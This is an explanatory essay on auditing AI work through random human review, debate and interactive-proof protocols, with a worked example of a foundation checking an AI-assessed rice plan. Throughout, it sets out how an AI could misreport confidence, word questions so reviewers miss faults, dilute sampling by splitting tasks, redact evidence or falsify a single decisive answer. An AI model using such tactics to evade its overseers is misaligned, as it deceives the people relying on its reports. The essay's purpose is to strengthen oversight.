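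There is some evidence that AIs misreport when they benefit from it. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found in experiments that language-model agents systematically overstated their confidence when it affected what a platform allocated to them. The paper's proposed remedy includes audits whose probability doesn't depend on what an agent reports. In the flag-and-audit protocol, the probability does depend on the report. An AI that doesn't flag a bad answer reduces its chance of review from 1 to ρ, so the penalty for a miss has to be large enough to offset that reduction.

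### Scaling up what the lottery finds

Flagged answers are much more likely to be bad than unflagged ones, and the judge sees all of them. The answers that people review are therefore a poor guide to the rest. Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers and flags 500, of which 200 are bad. Another 190 bad answers are among the 9,500 it doesn't flag. With an audit rate of 5%, the expected results are:

| | Answers | Reviewed | Bad ones found | Each one counts as | Estimated bad answers |
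|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 475 | 9.5 | 20 | 190 |

About 21% of the reviewed answers are bad, but only 3.9% of all the answers are. To correct for this difference, the foundation divides each result by the probability that the case would be reviewed, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A bad answer that had a 1 in 20 chance of review represents itself and, on average, 19 others that nobody saw. The estimated number of bad answers is the sum of 1/π*ᵢ* over the bad answers found, where π*ᵢ* is the probability of reviewing answer *i*.

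The estimate is right on average, but a single draw can be well off. In this example the standard deviation is about 60, so an estimate of 130 or 250 bad answers among the unflagged ones would not be unusual. At an audit rate of 1%, reviewers would find about two bad answers on average, and in 15% of audits they would find none, giving an estimate of zero.

Auditors can use the same correction when they deliberately oversample rare cases. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of an AI that matches patients with clinical trials, a clinician reviewed about equal numbers of cases from four groups, which made up 82.1%, 8.2%, 5.8% and 4.0% of the full set of 552 patient–trial comparisons. The correction gives each review from the largest group a weight of about 3.3 and each review from the smallest a weight of about 0.16. Without these weights,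 the smallest group would affect the overall result six times as much as it should.

Weighting corrects for how the foundation picked the cases, but not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad answers they see, they will find 4.75 on average in the 5% lottery, and the foundation will estimate 95 bad answers when there are 190. Reviewing more cases would narrow the uncertainty around 95 without correcting the error.

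### How high the audit rate has to be

An audit can also discourage an AI from giving bad answers. Agarwal and colleagues start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. The theory can apply even if the AI doesn't consciously make this calculation, because by an "incentive" they mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely.

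Suppose an AI gives a bad answer and doesn't flag it. It gains *g* if nobody finds out and loses *L* if a reviewer does. The answer reaches a reviewer with probability ρ, and the reviewer recognises the fault with probability *d*, so the chance of being caught is ρ*d*. The AI's average gain is

(1 − ρ*d*) × *g* − ρ*d* × *L*.

This is negative, and training discourages the bad answer, only if

ρ > *g* / (*d* × (*g* + *L*)).

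With a gain of 1 and a loss of 19, the required audit rate depends on the reviewers as follows:

| Chance that a reviewer recognises the fault | Audit rate must exceed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |
| 4% | 125% |

If the reviewer's chance of seeing a problem is 5% or lower, no audit rate is high enough, because the AI would still gain from bad answers even if every answer were reviewed. That chance depends partly on how the question is worded. If the foundation draws the drainage leaf and the question mentions coastal farms, the reviewer may have an 80% chance of seeing the problem. If the question asks only about a "suitable site", her chance may be 4%. An AI that controls the wording could defeat the audit by choosing the second version, without any influence over which leaves are drawn. Misleading context would work just as well, so the foundation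 should have someone else write the questions and collect the evidence for the leaves it draws.

Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a fault. In the clinical-trial study, the clinician looked again at 15 comparisons and left 10 as ambiguous. One comment was that a gap would be "acceptable if listed as a to-do at the screening visit". The difficulty was whether to read the trial's criteria literally or as a first screening would apply them. An AI that knew which reading a reviewer preferred could word its answer accordingly.

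The simple condition ignores false alarms. Suppose the auditor flags half of the good answers and none of the bad ones, and the audit rate is 5%. Reviewers condemn 80% of the bad answers they see but also 10% of the good ones. A bad answer then has a 4% chance (0.05 × 0.8) of being condemned. A good answer has a 52.5% chance of being reviewed, and so a 5.25% chance of being condemned. Training on these verdicts would penalize good answers more often than bad ones. Agarwal and colleagues' own condition covers this case by requiring that a bad answer be more likely to be condemned than a good one, by a wide enough margin for the penalty to outweigh the gain. They also warn that all these rates can drift as the AIs adapt.

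Penalties work least well against an AI that is pursuing a large gain. If the gain is 100 and the loss is still 19, even reviewing every answer will deter the AI only if reviewers recognise the fault more than 84% of the time. Penalties are also hard for the foundation to impose, because it probably bought its AI from a company and can't retrain it. The foundation can reject a plan, report the fault or change suppliers, but these may not be losses for the AI in any sense that affects its behaviour.

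### Why not let people choose the sample?

A programme officer might find random review wasteful, because she knows which branches of the tree look weak and would rather not spend a reviewer's time on whether the AI copied a figure correctly. She has a strong case if the aim is to find faults. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of hiring decisions that a computer score rated as most biased found 55% of the harmed candidates. Reviewing a random 5% found 6%, as did choosing decisions by the candidates' demographic group. A score chose those decisions rather than a person, but someone who had farmed on the coast might do as well with the rice plan by going straight to drainage.

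However, such a sample is a poor basis for estimating how often the AI is wrong. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that the conversations human graders see are often those that attracted a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. To show the effect, they used PRISM, a dataset in which people had rated every response they got from various chatbots, so the true averages were known. They simulated a sample that was about twice as likely to include responses people had rejected, then estimated satisfaction as if the sample were random.

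The estimates were biased, and collecting more ratings did not reduce the bias. In an invented example, people reject 20% of responses, and each rejected response is twice as likely as an accepted one to enter the sample. Rejected responses then make up 40/(40 + 80), or a third, of the sample, whether it contains 120 responses or 12,000. A larger sample only makes the wrong estimate look more precise. In Kawano and colleagues' test, intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so far less often, even though the bias the researchers introduced was no worse than that of a typical opt-in online survey.

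If a foundation knew the selection rates, it could correct for them by weighting, as with the flagged answers. But a person who chooses leaves by judgment doesn't know the probability that she would have opened each one, and for some leaves it is zero. Kawano and colleagues point out that no one can tell from the graded cases alone how the selection worked or whether a correction for it is right.

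A person's choices are also easier to predict than random ones. Suppose the officer always opens the branches about budgets and staff because she understands them. An AI trained on several hundred of her past reviews could learn to be careful in those branches and careless about soils, and her checks would still find good work.

The foundation can keep most of the benefit of her judgment by letting her set each leaf's chance of review instead of picking the leaves. She might give leaves that worry her a 50% chance and every other leaf at least 1%. The leaves people read are then drawn at random, and because every probability is known and above zero, weighting still gives a fair estimate of the total.

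### Looking hardest where misses are likely

The AI's misses are by definition among the cases it didn't flag, and so are any confident errors like those of DeepMind's fact-checker. People who check only the flagged cases can greatly overestimate how well the AI performs.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) found this with a language model that labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model labelled fewer than 1% of office jobs as remote, so anyone who checked only the postings it flagged would have been satisfied. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long ones were for better-paid jobs. A standard analysis of the labels therefore understated the extra pay in remote jobs by nearly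 40%. Removing the misses eliminated this error, while removing the false positives had no effect.

The foundation's AI could have the same weakness, flagging a problem that the plan's summary mentions and missing one that appears once in an appendix. Most unflagged leaves are fine, so reviewers who check a simple random sample will mostly read leaves without problems. Farahat's solution is to divide the cases into groups, sample from every group, and sample most heavily where misses are likely.

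Return to the 9,500 unflagged answers and suppose that 950 of them apply results from one place to another, as the drainage leaf does. People suspect that the AI is bad at these, and it is. They contain 152 of the 190 bad answers. The foundation can divide its 475 reviews in two ways:

| | Unflagged answers | Bad | Reviews at an even 5% | Bad found | Reviews when shifted | Bad found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
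| From one place to another | 950 | 152 | 47.5 | 7.6 | 190 | 30.4 |
| Everything else | 8,550 | 38 | 427.5 | 1.9 | 285 | 1.3 |

The shifted audit finds more than three times as many bad answers with the same number of reviews. It also estimates the total more precisely, with a standard deviation of about 41 instead of 60. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the large group, where each review stands for 30 answers. Farahat had the same problem on a larger scale, since one reading in his largest unflagged group could stand for 300 postings.

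*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a rule for dividing the reviews. The chance of reviewing a case should be proportional to how uncertain its result is, but never below a fixed minimum. For a group in which a share *m* of the answers are good, this uncertainty is √(*m*(1 − *m*)), which is greatest when half are good and close to zero when nearly all are. For the invented figures, the rule would give about 180 reviews to the small group and 295 to the large one, almost the same as in the table. Nobody knows the shares in advance, so the paper suggests estimating them from a first random round and using the estimates to plan a second. Because of the minimum, cases still have a chance of being reviewed when an AI or a person has wrongly declared their group safe.

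Reviewing the same number of cases from groups of very different sizes can give a less accurate estimate than not grouping at all. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of exam questions, grouped by how confident the model was. With 200 human labels, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size. By the usual formula, a plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points. The foundation should give a group more than its proportional share of reviews only where it has some reason to expect faults.

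### Keeping the audit going, and keeping it blind

Continuing random audits by people can give more accurate estimates than auditing the AI once and relying on the measured error rates, though a single audit takes less work. Ameur and colleagues tested a version of the single audit on partly simulated data, where an AI judge scored four AI agents. One method corrected the judge's scores using its error rates on an earlier set of cases. The resulting estimates of the agents' success rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, and the method never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. With continuing random audits by people, the largest average error was below 0.3 points.

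The one-off correction failed because a judge's errors depend on the kind of case. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three AI judges of web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that tends to produce long runs would therefore get an unfairly low score. In the foundation's case, training could push an AI towards the kind of answers that its checkers handle badly, or the AI could produce them deliberately.

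Officials who watch an audit as it runs may be tempted to stop when the result looks settled. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every case contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of audits, because a chance run of good or bad cases was likely to shift the interval away from it at some point. Intervals designed for repeated checking contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of audits, though they were wider. The foundation could use those intervals, or fix the number of reviews beforehand and stick to it.

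Reviewers should also see only the information they need to judge a case. In Farahat's study, when a person could see the salary in a posting, their decisions about whether the job was remote varied with pay about three times as steeply as when the salary was hidden. He calls the difference suggestive but not conclusive. An AI read the audit records first, and Farahat then made or reconciled every decision, so the study is not a pure test of human readers. The foundation could hide whether the AI flagged a leaf or the lottery picked it, since a reviewer who knows that the AI flagged it will probably expect a fault.

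Hiding text can also hide useful evidence. When Farahat removed whole sentences that mentioned pay, in 6% to 12% of postings he also removed the evidence that the job was remote. If the foundation lets its AI black out the parts of a plan that might bias a reviewer, the AI could also remove the sentence about drainage.

### A fault that occurs only once

A low audit rate is good at finding problems that recur across many plans. Suppose the AI hides one fatal leaf in each of 100 plans, and the foundation reviews 5% of unflagged leaves at random. The chance that a reviewer sees at least one fatal leaf is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If reviewers recognise only half of the faults they see, the chance of catching at least one is still 92%.

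Random review will usually miss any particular fault. At a 5% sampling rate, the drainage leaf has a 95% chance of going unread, and the foundation's reviewers don't have time to read even 5% of the leaves. If the AI flags ten leaves of the rice plan and reviewers have time for ten more, they can check only about 1% of the other 990. Random review might expose the AI's habit after many plans, but by then the foundation would have paid for most of them. It would be unlikely to catch an AI that planned to deceive the foundation only once, on the plan that mattered most to it.

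The AI can lower that 1% if it draws up the list of leaves. By splitting dull budget questions into hundreds of smaller ones, it could turn 1,000 leaves into 10,000. Ten random reviews would then have only about a 0.1% chance of reaching the drainage leaf. The foundation could prevent this by randomly drawing a main branch first, then one of the questions beneath it, and so on down the tree. Splitting the budget questions would then not change the chance of drawing the branch about coastal farms. The AI could still add many other leaves to the drainage leaf's own branch to make it less likely to be drawn, which is a reason for people to set the upper levels of the tree themselves. Random review also can't reach the drainage question if the AI never put it in the tree.

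Adding more random reviews is an inefficient way to catch a single fault, because people must read half of the leaves to have an even chance of seeing it. The foundation would do better to list the questions whose answers could each make a plan fail and have people answer those every time, as Tan and colleagues recommend for protected aspects of a paper. It can also reduce how much depends on any one answer, which matters just as much for random checks on the steps within one computation. For the rice, it could pay for a small plot on a coastal farm before committing to three years at the station.

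## Proofs that a few random checks of human answers can suffice

A random check of twenty leaves will usually miss the one that should lead us to reject the rice plan. Random checks work much better when no single leaf can decide the result. Computer scientists have proved that fairly few checks are enough for procedures of that kind, even those that use millions of human answers.

Suppose the foundation has a written procedure for assessing field trials, which specifies which questions to ask agronomists and how to turn their answers into a decision. Following it would take thousands of human answers, so an AI that has learned to predict agronomists' answers fills them in itself and reports that the result is "fund". The foundation wants to know whether asking people every question would have given the same result, but it can ask only a few.

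This resembles an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a much weaker verifier that a computation has the claimed result. The best-known theorems about such proofs apply to computations whose every step has an exact mathematical definition. Here, many steps consist of asking a person, whom the theory, like Irving's analysis, treats as an oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the best-known theorems are false for computations that consult an oracle, so researchers needed new ones.

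### Two AIs and one disputed step

Their own solution uses two AIs. One writes a record of the whole procedure. The other can run the same procedure, and if the record is wrong, it points to a step that shows the mistake. The checker looks only at that step, so the number of human judgments stays constant however long the procedure is. In their main example, a language model drafts a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, and a person reads a few sentences instead of the whole document.

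Doubly-efficient debate gets its name from limiting the work of both the honest AI and the checker. The honest AI does little more computation than the procedure requires, and the checker does far less. The honest AI can win with a modest amount of computation even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, whereas in the 2018 version of debate it might have needed an exponential amount.

For the rice plan, a good opponent would point to the answer about drainage, and one question to an agronomist would settle the matter. But if both AIs have the same mistaken idea of what agronomists would say, neither will object. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would use no human feedback after training and would trust the first AI's answer unless the second found a flaw, so nobody would notice the shared mistake.

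### One AI and a robust computation

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose a method that uses only one AI, which need not be honest. The method works if the computation is robust, meaning that changing at most a small fraction, ε, of the human answers doesn't change the result. They argue that human judgment is error-prone, so a result that a few different answers would overturn doesn't mean much.

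Suppose ε is 5%. An AI that reports a false result must then have falsified more than 5% of the answers. Each randomly chosen answer has at least a 5% chance of being a false one, so the chance that 90 checks all miss is at most 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. It makes no difference whether the record contains a hundred thousand answers or ten million. The number of checks depends on how much the AI has to falsify:

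| Share of answers the AI must falsify | Checks needed for a 99% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

The foundation's twenty checks would almost be enough at 20%, but at 5% they would miss the fraud 36% of the time.

A procedure can be robust for one plan and fragile for another. Suppose it recommends funding only if all 1,000 leaves get a favourable answer. If agronomists would reject 50 of the leaves, the AI has to falsify all 50, or 5% of the record, to get the plan funded. If they would reject only the drainage leaf, one false answer is enough, and 90 checks will miss it 91% of the time. The foundation can't tell from the AI's report which kind of plan it has. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the computation is robust for every possible input, but the foundation would have to establish that for its own procedure.

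Chen and colleagues prove that in the simplest setting, where no question depends on the answer to another, the checker needs on the order of 1/ε human answers, so halving ε roughly doubles that number. Each halving of the chance of accepting a false result adds another batch of about the same size. The theorem doesn't give the exact multiple of 1/ε, so the 90 checks above are only a rough guide to how many the protocol needs.

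Besides robustness, the theorem assumes that the checker has an exact description of the procedure and that people always give the same answer to the same question. It puts no limit on the AI's computing power. The work for the checker's computer grows with the number of questions, and only the work for people stays small.

### Proving that the questions are the right ones

Random checks alone would miss an AI that replaces a hard question with an easy one and answers the easy one correctly. Each line of the record contains a question and an answer. Suppose that at line 412 the procedure calls for the question "Will yields at the station predict yields on coastal farms?" The AI could instead write "Is the station a suitable site for a controlled trial?" and the answer "yes". If the foundation checks line 412, an agronomist will confirm the answer.

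Chen and colleagues close the loophole by making the AI prove that the procedure really calls for the questions it shows:

1. The AI runs the procedure and claims that the complete record leads to "fund". It goes through an interactive proof of this with the checker, who ends up with a list of lines to read.
2. The AI sends the questions and answers on those lines. The checker puts the questions to people, compares their answers with the AI's, and tests whether the lines fit what the AI said in the first step.
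3. The AI proves that applying the procedure to this plan produces exactly those questions on exactly those lines.

The checker rejects the result if anything fails. Step 3 takes no human time. If the questions depend only on the plan, working out which question belongs on line 412 is ordinary computation, which a classic interactive proof can verify.

The proof in step 1 is an interactive proof of proximity. The checker reads only a few lines of the record and learns only that the record is close to one that leads to "fund". Robustness makes this enough, because if the honest record leads to "don't fund", so does every record close to it.

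Suppose the AI is lying about the result. If it changes an answer on one of the listed lines, people will contradict it, and if it changes a question, it will almost certainly fail step 3. If it shows the true questions and answers instead, the checker is reading lines from the honest record, which is far from any record that leads to "fund", so the proof from step 1 will almost certainly fail.

This protects the whole text that a reviewer sees. The AI can't reword a question, and it can't add or remove background material, provided the procedure specifies that material. For example, the procedure might require the agronomist to see every trial that a particular search returns. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle stand for search results as well as human judgment, so the checker can verify a search by running it again. The AI would then risk discovery if it showed the agronomist two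 favourable trials and left out four unfavourable ones. However, her question would now depend on the search result, which makes the proof harder.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Many sensible procedures choose later questions based on earlier answers. If an agronomist says that the station and the farms have different soils, the next question might be whether the difference could reverse the result. If she says that the soils match, the next question might be about pests. Working out what the second question should have been requires a human answer to the first, so step 3 is no longer ordinary computation.

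The AI could give another proof of proximity, showing that its later questions follow from a record of earlier answers that is close to the true one. But many records are close to the true one, so the AI could wait until it knew which later lines the checker wanted, then rely on whichever earlier record produced the easiest questions on those lines. For example, changing one answer about soils might replace a series of awkward follow-up questions.

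Chen and colleagues therefore make the AI commit to its record before the checker names any lines. They sort the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The AI then sends a checksum for each level, which is a string computed from that level's questions and answers. If two different records are both close to a third, their checksums always differ, so the AI can start from a slightly false record but can't switch to another one later. The AI then works backwards, proving that the result follows from the record, that the last level's questions follow from the levels before it, and so on down to the first questions, which depend only on the plan.

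The number of human answers now grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels. Robustness also becomes harder, because Chen and colleagues count a changed answer as a single change even if it leads to different questions and affects many later lines. Suppose a procedure skips every question about drainage once somebody has called the station "standard". A single false answer would remove all of those questions, so the procedure may well not be robust.

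In another version, the number of human answers doesn't grow with the number of levels. The AI commits to the whole record with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and proves that the record follows the procedure. The checker then picks 2/ε lines at random for the AI to reveal. If ε is 5%, the checker sees 40 lines and misses the fraud at most 13% of the time. Repeating the process lowers that risk. This version is safe only if the AI can't find two records with the same fingerprint. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, question whether oversight should rest on unproven assumptions like this one, which AI is bringing under increasing scrutiny.

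They replace the hash with a method based on cross-examination. The checker restores the AI's saved state before asking for each piece of the record, so the AI can't tailor its answers to the other questions. The method fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't restore.

The AI also must not be able to predict which lines will be checked. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, prove this with a simple majority vote. Suppose a record has 1,000 answers and the AI knows that the checker will look at the first twenty. It can search for a case where people would say yes to those twenty questions and no to the other 980, then falsify at least 481 answers and claim that the majority said yes. All twenty checks would still pass. Their protocol, in which the AI hands over a finished proof without any back and forth, uses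 a secret key to hide which lines the checker will examine.

### A test with 67 million answers

Guan and colleagues also wrote the first working implementation of such a protocol. Instead of people, they used the kind of digit classifier that served as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. Each computation showed the classifier many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether most of its verdicts supported a given digit. As the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million, the median number of checks stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

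So few checks were enough because the researchers had picked 50 images with very robust results. Overturning a typical result would have required changing about 31% of the classifier's answers. For the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as simply running them. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a checker could have estimated these majorities without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes necessary when a computation does more than count the answers.

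The views were also random, whereas the debaters in 2018 picked pixels to mislead the judge. The experiment therefore measures how little checking is needed to confirm a robust result, but it doesn't test what happens when an adversary chooses the evidence. Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### When one answer can decide everything

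Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol of this kind can work for every computation. Goldwasser and Kalai explain why. An AI can follow a procedure faithfully except for changing one human answer, which leaves every other step valid. If the result depends on that answer, the checker can discover the change only by asking that question. Since any answer could be the changed one, the checker has to ask nearly all the questions. A longer conversation with the AI doesn't help, nor does assuming that the AI has limited computing power.

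*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) illustrates the computation behind this proof with the search for a drug. A table has a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, and the AI claims that some molecule passes all the tests. If there are 1,000 tests, the AI could present a molecule that passes 999 of them and lie about the last. A checker who repeats twenty tests at random has a 2% chance of catching the lie, and needs to repeat 990 for a 99% chance. The foundation faces the same problem if it funds only plans without a fatal flaw.

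In debate, an honest opponent can avoid the problem by naming the false answer. Chiesa and colleagues propose another way, in which each reviewer digitally signs the question and answer together. The AI can't alter or invent an answer without forging a signature, and a short proof can show that the whole record uses only signed answers. A second funder could then confirm what the foundation's reviewers had said without asking them again. But the reviewers would still have to answer and sign every question, so signatures prevent tampering without saving them time. The foundation also has to trust them to sign only genuine answers and keep their signing keys safe.

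Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But if a false answer at any leaf can be fatal, redundancy increases the number of checks needed. Suppose five people answer each of the 1,000 leaves. The AI now has to falsify three answers instead of one to hide the drainage problem, but the share of false answers falls from 0.1% (one in 1,000) to 0.06% (three in 5,000). For a 99% chance of catching at least one false answer, the foundation would have to check about 3,900 answers instead of 990.

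Repetition does make a procedure robust if only a few questions are critical. With ten critical questions and nine people answering each, the AI would have to falsify five of the 90 answers, or 5.6%. But the foundation could then collect all 90 answers itself. The protocols save the most time when a conclusion rests on a great many different questions, none of them decisive, such as a large set of independent comparisons between stations and farms. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn their suggestion about redundancy into a theory.

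They also give a protocol that needs just one query and no robustness, but it works only if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a very regular kind of function. Programmers can convert a database into that form, but human judgment isn't known to have such structure.

### When the people are wrong

Zhang and colleagues point out that these proofs treat human answers as correct by definition. The proofs establish that the AI has reported what people would say to the questions in the procedure. If the procedure asks whether the station is a "suitable site", the agronomist will say yes, the AI will truthfully record that answer, and the proof will succeed. Whoever writes the procedure therefore controls the framing. An AI that draws up its own tree for each plan would keep this control and could prove that it had faithfully asked its own misleading questions. Chen and colleagues, whose protocols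 need a description of the computation in advance, list the case where the checker has none as an open problem.

Robustness gives some protection against honest mistakes. If a result holds no matter which 5% of the answers are changed, it also holds when people are wrong about up to 5% of the procedure's questions. But the 5% is a share of the questions the procedure asks, and systematic errors may be much more common among those than in the reviewers' ordinary work.

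Taking the majority answer helps with slips but not with misconceptions that reviewers share. Rephrasing a question can reveal that it is misleading, but a vote across the versions may hide the problem. Suppose two versions ask about a "suitable site" and the third asks about yields on coastal farms. If the answers are yes, yes and no, a majority vote gives yes and discards the only useful answer. The foundation should treat such a split as a reason to look more closely.

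Human inconsistency can also make an honest AI fail. The one-AI protocols assume that the oracle gives a fixed answer, and they reject the result if a single check fails. Suppose an honest AI predicts reviewers well, but the reviewer who checks a line disagrees with the AI's answer 2% of the time. The chance that all 90 checks pass is 0.98⁹⁰, or 16%, so the foundation would reject an honest record 84% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend doubly-efficient debate to human answers that vary at random, but their method still needs the second AI.

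Zhang and colleagues model the human as a checker who makes mistakes. For each task, someone has to supply limits on how often a check can pass a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. From these, Zhang and colleagues derive limits on the chances of accepting a false claim and of rejecting a true one. The goals of avoiding these two errors conflict, as they did for the conference schedule.

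In the 5% example, this conflict is severe. If a person makes a mistake on 2% of checks, a false result could pass each check with a probability of up to 0.95 + 0.02 = 0.97. Keeping the chance of accepting it to 1% then takes 152 checks, and a true result might pass all of them only 5% of the time. If the person makes a mistake on only 0.1% of checks, 92 checks are enough, and a true result passes them all at least 91% of the time. The foundation could instead allow a few failed checks, but it would need nearly 800 checks to tell a 2% failure rate from a 5% one with a 1% risk of error either way.

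Smaller and easier checks should reduce mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues work out when the gain is worth the extra checks. But the evidence on whether people can judge small pieces reliably is not encouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

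The foundation also needs evidence for the limit on human error. For checks against fixed records, it could plant known mistakes and count how many its reviewers miss. Wei Dai's objection about missing right answers applies when the question is whether station yields will carry over to farms, though old station trials of varieties that farmers have since grown on the coast could supply some of those answers.
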